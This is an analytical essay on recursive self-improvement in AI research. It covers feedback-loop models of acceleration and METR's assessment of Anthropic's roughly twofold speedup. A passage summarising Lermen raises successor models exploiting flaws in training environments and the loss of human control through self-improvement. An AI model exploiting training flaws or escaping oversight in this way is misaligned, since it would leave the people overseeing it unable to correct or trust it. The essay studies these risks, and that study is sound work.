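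The closest precursor to the lab view is K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler noted that AI progress already comes from research and development, and that AI systems can take over the tasks involved one at a time. One system might suggest architectures, another generate data and a third run tests. As more tasks became automatic, development would speed up without any system needing to modify itself. Drexler thought this was a more direct route to an intelligence explosion than a self-transforming agent, and that human oversight need not slow it down much. In his account a body of technology improves, and there doesn't have to be a "self" that improves itself.

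One objection to Drexler's picture is that every technology helps to build its successor. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips, and they use steel to build steelworks. Cunningham and colleagues made the same complaint about the loosest definitions of recursive self-improvement. The objection may also apply to AlphaEvolve's kernel, because software had been helping engineers to write faster software for decades before anyone suggested that computing companies were recursively improving themselves.

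Defenders of the lab view can answer that AI takes over the engineers' work. Better chip-design software speeds up particular steps and leaves the rest to the designer, whereas a better language model may be better at writing code, running experiments and producing training data, and might later become better at choosing research directions. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Until someone measures how much each model contributes to the next, "the lab improves itself" could mean little more than that a software company uses its own software.

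### When one system rewrites itself

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen argues that the term originally meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm on which it is running, as Yudkowsky put it in 2008. Lermen's example is a model that detects that its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. Present systems can't do this because they have no special insight into how they work. An AI doing research would probably select data, adjust settings and design training environments, then see whether the scores go up, as human researchers do.

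Lermen has a good case about the history of the phrase. But the idea is older than the phrase, and Good's machine didn't modify itself either, so it's hard to argue that the lab view abandons the idea.

Lermen's more important claim is that the two kinds of improvement would have different consequences. A system that understood itself could make a change, see the effect and make the next change almost immediately, so he thinks a very fast takeoff would be likely. Automated research would be slower, because the automated researchers don't understand what they are changing and may be working on a system other than themselves. AlphaEvolve supports this, since its gains took months to feed back into AlphaEvolve itself. A lab can run thousands of agents in parallel, but it still has to train the next model before it can use it. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development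 substantially, and he thinks either kind of improvement would by default end in humans losing control.

The other difference concerns goals. According to Lermen, an AI that understood itself well enough to rewrite itself would probably know how its preferences were stored, so it might be able to keep them intact. An AI that trains a successor, like people training AI now, has to get its intended goals into a network it doesn't understand, and small errors could add up over several generations. The successor might also exploit flaws in training environments that a less capable model had designed.

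*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum discussion, opens with a post that separates "easy" self-improvement, in which AI researchers replace human ones, from a "hard" kind, in which a system changes its design but keeps all its memories and goals. The post concludes that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment, because there is no successor whose goals could differ. One commenter reasonably asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The hard kind is safe because it is defined as keeping the same goals, not because the system edits itself.

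Lermen's argument is better because it depends on understanding, which a system can lack even when it edits itself. SelfWrite changed its own weights by comparing its activations on right and wrong answers, a method that would not reveal how its goals were stored. A lab could train a separate successor and still have good enough tools to check what goals the successor had learned. So whether goals survive seems to depend mainly on how well the editor understands the system it is changing, and only indirectly on whether the editor is that system. Lermen allows that automated researchers might eventually find designs that are easier to understand, which could make self-improvement in his sense possible. The lab's loop would then have produced the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

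### Where the signal comes from

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is. His concern is what keeps a loop improving, and he doesn't object to counting companies as selves. He argues that how people draw the boundary around a system affects what they can understand about its abilities. Inside the boundary, something has to generate a signal that distinguishes better from worse, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. He thinks a model can't yet generate equally good signals across the different layers of its own architecture.

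Salvaggio borrows part of this from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, 2026), a survey which holds that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." In programming and mathematics, a test or a proof checker can often supply the signal. Training on answers that a computer can check has brought large gains in both fields. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. He also worries that a large group of agents may have similar ideas because they may be many copies of one model. He expects such agents to converge on the same tasks unless they have a source of variety, and compares the result to the howl of a microphone held too close to its speaker.

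His main evidence is an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed badly at the rest. They used feedback poorly and carried on with approaches that were plainly not working. Newer models may do better, but the pattern fits what Clark reported from inside Anthropic on *Odd Lots* that June. He said that safety researchers get good results when they give each agent a different direction. Otherwise, the agents tend to pursue formulaic ideas, which he called "entropy collapse".

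An experiment in Anthropic's essay had the opposite result. Agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents can do excellent research when someone else supplies the signal, but do much worse when they have to find it themselves.

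Treating the lab as the thing that improves itself answers part of Salvaggio's question. The lab includes the researchers who choose problems and notice dead ends, so the loop doesn't have to run on the model's own signals. His objection therefore applies mainly to the fully autonomous version. But this answer makes it harder to call the process AI self-improvement, because the loop relies on counting human judgement as part of the self. Some of that judgement comes from outside the lab. When a lab buys training environments from another firm, the expert who decides, for example, what counts as a good buyout works outside the lab, so what the model learns from that expert's criteria is partly an improvement the lab has paid someone else to make.

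## How strong must the feedback be, and does the answer depend on where the boundary is drawn?

A lab's feedback loop can run for years without speeding up progress. Each better model helps the staff find the next improvement, but each improvement also leaves fewer easy ones to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. Cunningham et al. and Burtsev each express that comparison as a number that must exceed one. Moving the boundary can be enough to change whether the number exceeds one.

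### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues begin with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a lab can train an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Ȧ ("A-dot") is the speed at which *A* is rising. *C* is the capability of the lab's models, which depends on *A* and on the computing power used in training.

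Each link between these quantities is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a lab with 1% more researchers finds improvements 0.6% faster, the elasticity is 0.6.

Suppose *A* rises by 1% while the lab's staff and computing power stay fixed. This affects Ȧ in two ways. The direct effect, ε(Ȧ,A), covers everything that would happen without AI's help, mainly that new ideas get harder to find. The other effect goes through the models. Higher efficiency raises capability by ε(C,A) percent, and each percent of capability raises Ȧ by ε(Ȧ,C) percent. The total is:

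$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

If *A* rises by 1 percent and Ȧ rises by 𝓔 percent, the growth rate Ȧ/*A* changes by about 𝓔 − 1 percent. The growth rate therefore rises only if 𝓔 is greater than one, which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

In a hypothetical lab, *A* is initially growing by 10% a month. The direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. Then 𝓔 = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. By the time *A* has doubled, its growth rate has fallen to 8.7% a month, and after another doubling it is 7.6%. Progress slows even with the models' help, though without them the growth rate would have fallen to 6.6% after the first doubling. If a 1% gain in capability sped up research by 1.4% instead, 𝓔 would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise to 10.7%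 after the first doubling and 11.5% after the second.

The elasticities can also change over time. If AI speeds up only one part of training, progress may accelerate for a while and then stall because the other parts are still slow. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Similarly, a lab that automated everything except choosing research directions would stall at that step. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some improvements have a low ceiling. If a kernel like the one AlphaEvolve tuned already runs at 50% of the hardware's potential, it can become at most twice as fast.

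### 15% needed, about 9% estimated

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiments and AI labour into a single quantity called research effort, *R*. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The return to research is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research effort. They set it at 1, because *A* and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Historical data on computing power suggest a value of 6.5 for the last term, so the middle term has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so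 switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain compounds at about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three terms 0.56. On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

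This is a very rough estimate, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. The fourfold uplift is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and it came from users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research needs chips as well as labour, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones.

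The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that *A* triples each year, but they list other estimates that range from 2.5-fold for large models to tenfold. With their other figures unchanged, 2.5-fold growth would raise the threshold to 18%, and tenfold growth would lower it to 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. I therefore think "not yet" is the best guess, but the data are weak.

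*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also holds staff and computing power fixed but gets a more favourable answer. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given set of chips can do on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks without giving the lab any additional automated researchers.

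The returns to capability and efficiency must each exceed one. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded one 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The return to efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

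The two results can be reconciled, because a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later. The 0.56 describes how much models have helped so far, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and an improvement in AI research spreads in much the same way if it leads to more than its own size in further improvement. The reproduction number is:

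$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a*, the recursive gain, is how much a small increase in capability would raise research productivity if nothing limited it. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that reaches the next system after losses in testing, integration and training. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then 𝓡 is 0.75. An improvement worth 10 points leads to another 7.5, then 5.6, and so on. The gains add up to a substantial 40 points, but they die out. If the lab then fixes its code review so that 80% of the potential gain gets through, 𝓡 rises to 1.2 and each round is larger than the last. The lab has crossed the threshold, even though the model is exactly as capable as before.

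The formula doesn't include the speed of progress. If a lab doubles its staff and chips, it uses up the easy improvements twice as fast and gets the benefits of feedback twice as fast, so the balance between them stays the same. Fast progress therefore doesn't mean that 𝓡 exceeds one, because a rich lab at 0.75 can progress quickly through spending alone.

𝓡 can be above one without fast progress. If it is only just above one, a lab may amplify its gains so slowly that nobody notices the difference. The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast gains can grow. With 𝓡 at 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, an initial lead from feedback takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however many chips the lab buys.

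One of Burtsev's simulations starts from these values, with 𝓡 at 0.75. As AI improves, more of the potential gain gets through, and 𝓡 climbs to about 1.06. Then progress becomes harder and 𝓡 drops below one again. The simulation still reaches an illustrative threshold for human-level AI after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. These figures depend on values Burtsev picked to show different kinds of behaviour, and aren't forecasts.

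The length of the cycle matters even more for the most extreme scenarios. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can't shoot up to infinity in a finite time unless the time it takes to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Many economic models make Ȧ proportional to a power of *A*, and in those models any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity. Ord gives a counterexample:

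$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

In this equation the growth rate rises with *A*, but *A* is finite at every date. So progress can keep accelerating without reaching the mathematical singularity that people often associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Two labs below one, and a pair above it

So far each calculation has dealt with a single system. Now take two invented labs, A and B, that learn from each other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. An improvement at either lab leads to 0.7 times its own size in further improvement there, and 0.4 times its size at the other lab. Suppose Lab A makes a gain of 10 points:

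| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Both labs | Lab A if it were isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 2.4 |

In isolation, Lab A's gain fades away. When the labs are connected, the total grows by 10% each round. In Burtsev's network model, the four numbers go into a small table called a reproduction matrix:

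$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's spectral radius determines the outcome. It is the factor by which the network's total gains grow or shrink each round, once the split between its members has settled. Here the gains settle into an even split, so each lab's next gain is 0.7 times its own last gain plus 0.4 times the other lab's equal gain. The spectral radius is therefore 1.1.

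Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether AI development is amplifying itself. Someone who takes the lab as the unit gets 0.7 and concludes that it isn't, while someone who takes the pair gets 1.1 and concludes that it is. Measuring only Lab A can also easily mislead, because its gains stop shrinking after the second round and start to rise, as if the lab had crossed the threshold on its own.

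The result depends on how much transfers between the labs. If the transfer were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the pair's feedback would be 0.9 and the gains would fade. The break-even transfer is 0.3 for two labs and 0.15 for three similar labs that each learn from both of the others.

Burtsev simulates a larger version of this with three organisations. In one scenario, they are open and learn a lot from each other, and each has a feedback strength below one. In another, they are closed, and the leader's feedback strength is exactly one. The open group gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group, even though the open organisations put in 20% less research effort.

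The model assumes that whatever one lab learns adds to what the other already knows. Real labs often discover the same things at about the same time, so the transfer adds much less. Nobody has good measurements of either the 0.7 or the 0.4.

The same arithmetic applies if the two members are teams within one lab, one training the models and the other building their scaffolds. Each team's own loop could be too weak to sustain itself. But better models could lead to better scaffolds, which help train better models, and this effect could be strong enough to push the pair above one. Somebody who studied only the weights, or only the scaffold, would miss the feedback between the teams.

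### Who pays for the chips?

Computing power raises the same problem. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds computing power fixed, so if a lab doubles its chips and progress speeds up, the speedup doesn't count toward meeting it. That makes sense if the money for the chips came from an unrelated source. But a lab may be able to afford more chips because its last model sold well. If the boundary includes the customers and their money, the new chips are a product of the feedback loop.

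*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological feedback, which links research sectors to each other, with economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to their own model. Leaving out data and the computing power that runs AI researchers, their condition is:

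$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}}_{\text{research loop}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,T}}_{\text{income buys training}} + \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}}_{\text{income buys experiments}} > 1$$

*Y* is income, *T* is computing power for training and *E* is computing power for experiments. With no income effect, the last two terms disappear and the condition is the same as before.

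The invented lab with 𝓔 = 0.8 has a research loop of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Suppose that a 1% gain in capability raises its income by 0.5%, that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more compute for experiments speeds up research by 0.4%. The second term is then 0.25 and the third 0.17, for a total of 1.08. With the same models, staff and algorithms, the lab that was slowing down is now accelerating, because the calculation includes what its customers pay. (It also assumes that spending on chips rises in step with income.)

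Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money labs spend comes from outside investment rather than revenue. That money is arguably part of the loop if investors provide it because the last model was impressive. If they are instead acting on a general enthusiasm for technology shares, the money is outside help, and the loop could stop when that enthusiasm fades.

The boundary can be wider still, taking in chip technology and chip production as well as the lab's software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of these three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are higher for all three together. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show how much the answer can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

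In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But a wider boundary also includes slower processes, such as building chip factories and power stations, which takes years, whereas a lab can install better training code in an afternoon. If the boundary also includes investors and customers, the claim that AI improves itself becomes mostly a claim about the economy.

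### When something else runs short

The most common objection to a software-only explosion is that ideas need testing. A lab with only enough chips for 20 large experiments a month gains little from a thousand extra proposals. In the condition, ε(Ȧ,C) falls as AI improves, because thinking no longer limits the lab's progress.

How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace computing power, for example through better-designed experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. If it is above one, the two are substitutes, and an explosion is at least possible. If it is below one, they are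 complements, and an explosion would require ideas to get so much easier to find over time that human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's result depended on how they measured compute. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so the inputs looked like strong substitutes. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs had responded by using far more of them per employee. But frontier models had also grown, so a full-size experiment had become more expensive. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

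The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took the ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate, for the same company and year, that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two estimates may count different things, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust the experiment-based result in particular, since it depends on the ratio staying constant. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for the objection at all, because that model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers.

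There is also some evidence that many of the best algorithms help mainly at large scale. If so, a lab with a fixed set of chips could keep finding better algorithms and gain little from them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found these algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year, and that a lab expecting no more chips might look for different improvements.

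Nathan Lambert makes a broader argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on Interconnects in March 2026. He accepts that models are now central to building their successors, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, for three reasons. First, agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together across many metrics. Second, agents running in parallel tend to repeat one another, as Salvaggio also argues, and people can supervise only so many of them. Third, labs have limited resources, so people will keep arguing over which experiments get the chips.

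An experiment by METR supports the second reason. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but had nearly stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of gains against spending comes from only one run.

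Losses alone don't prevent acceleration, however. Interconnects lists "without losing efficiency" among the requirements for recursive self-improvement, but Burtsev's formula shows that this is too strict. A lab that wastes half of every potential gain has a χ of 0.5, but if *a* is 5 and σ is 2, 𝓡 is still 1.25. Lambert also claims that losses increase as a lab adds more chips and agents, and a large enough increase would stop the loop. In this example, χ would only have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.4.

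## What do measurements inside AI labs show?

Only the labs have the data to work out how much a better model speeds up their own research. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published some of it, and Anthropic let researchers from METR examine much more. Anthropic reports smaller gains on measures closer to model improvement. Its engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to, its researchers think they get about four times as much done, and its models improve about twice as fast.

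### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic counts the lines of code that each engineer merges into its codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

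Over roughly the same period, Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80%. If anything, this figure is too low. Anthropic's method for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and the code not attributed to Claude includes some that ordinary software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

But a lab can produce more code without making faster progress. An AI may use 50 lines for a repair that a person would have made in 20. People also take on jobs they would once have skipped, because code now takes less effort to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to do that, so the fixes were presumably worth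 less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on it, and that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else:

$$\text{research output} = (\text{code})^{0.5} \times (\text{everything else})^{0.5}$$

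If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If half the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. The lab also needs chips, and if chips and researchers count equally, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes the lab about 1.7 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa did a more careful calculation of this kind using standard economic assumptions and concluded in July 2026, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

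In another test, which is closer to research, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

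A second test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

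Both tests compare one Claude model with another, so they measure the model or the agent. The results would be the same even if Anthropic had stopped using Claude for its own research.

### How much faster people think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should have excluded most of the work people took on because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

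By October the estimates had grown. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR had good reason to be wary of such estimates, because its own randomised trial in 2025 had shown how wrong they can be. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

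The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the error in their estimates is still relevant. They had done the work themselves and still thought AI had sped them up. Someone who does a job with AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it. Anthropic's researchers have the same problem, and it may be worse for them, because many have not worked without AI for some time.

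METR later repeated the experiment and presented the new data in its *February 2026 progress report*, as part of an effort to better measure the acceleration of AI research. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

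These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design. A randomised trial is the best way to measure uplift, but it becomes harder to run as the tools become more useful.

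Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on how they are designed and scored. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

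Another method is to study agent transcripts. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to put an upper limit on the gain. A transcript can help estimate how long a person would have needed for a task, but it can't show whether anyone would have done it without AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these methods measures how fast the models themselves get better. METR tried to measure this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations but no payment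 for its evaluations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models.

The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, employee surveys and records of AI use. It saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it neither requested nor received access to the models. It also saw when most employees had begun using each model. That date is important for measuring the lab's loop because a model can help build its successor months before its own release, or without ever being released.

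The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explainer. Not every model has to take every test. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one for the earlier period and one for the later, and divides the slopes:

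$$\text{speedup} = \frac{b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}}}$$

If the index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, the speedup would be 1.9. (These slopes are invented.) METR's main analysis did give 1.9, which means that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other calculations gave different answers:

| Calculation | Speedup |
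|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and METR found that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

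The result also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. In the invented example, if Anthropic's usual pace was 13 points a year and the earlier period was unusually slow, the speedup would be less than 1.5. METR acknowledges that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

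METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on evidence other than the index, and the team was not unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks whose results a computer or a person can easily grade. Success on such tasks doesn't always carry over to ordinary work. In an earlier METR study, which the *Notes* also summarise, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which leaves less room for the index to show further gains.

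Self-sustaining acceleration would require the slope to keep rising without more staff or chips, and a fit with one bend can't show that. Some commentators have still extrapolated from the doubling to much faster progress soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Scores from newer, unreleased models persuaded METR that the change in pace was probably lasting and not a single jump. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes. These findings make continued acceleration more plausible, but they don't measure the feedback, such as whether each point on the index makes research 15% more productive.

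### How much of the doubling came from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. If the lab now moves at 2.0 times its old pace, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and without it the lab would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR regards both the speedup and AI's share of it as very uncertain. At the same 80% share, AI would have added 0.24 times the old pace if the speedup were 1.3, and 1.6 times if it were 3.

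The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, made after weighing the possible causes. METR was confident in ruling out one cause of the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life".

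There may be no correct way to divide the credit between hiring and AI. A new employee can get more done by directing a dozen agents, and the agents can get more done if there are enough people to direct them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results had the same problem, since the gain from a new model depended on whether the agent already had the new scaffold. The gains Anthropic would have made from hiring alone and from AI alone might not add up to the gain it made from both.

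New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores across all developers began improving 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. That earlier acceleration was about as large as the one METR found, and it came when Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code. So a near-doubling in pace is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up research. Some of the ideas behind the latest gains may have come from people, with AI mainly helping to test them.

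### What Anthropic removed

Estimates of algorithmic progress might help to separate these explanations. METR saw some, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including these estimates, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

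Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since a precise account of how a lab doubled its pace would be useful to its competitors, but the redactions leave outsiders with a number they can't reproduce. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw all of it might disagree on the answer.

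Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and described it as plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

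METR discloses some weaknesses in the process too. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities work and safety work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its assessment is still much stronger evidence than a lab's description of itself, because METR controlled the methods and conclusions and saw data that contradicted a simple account.

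### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

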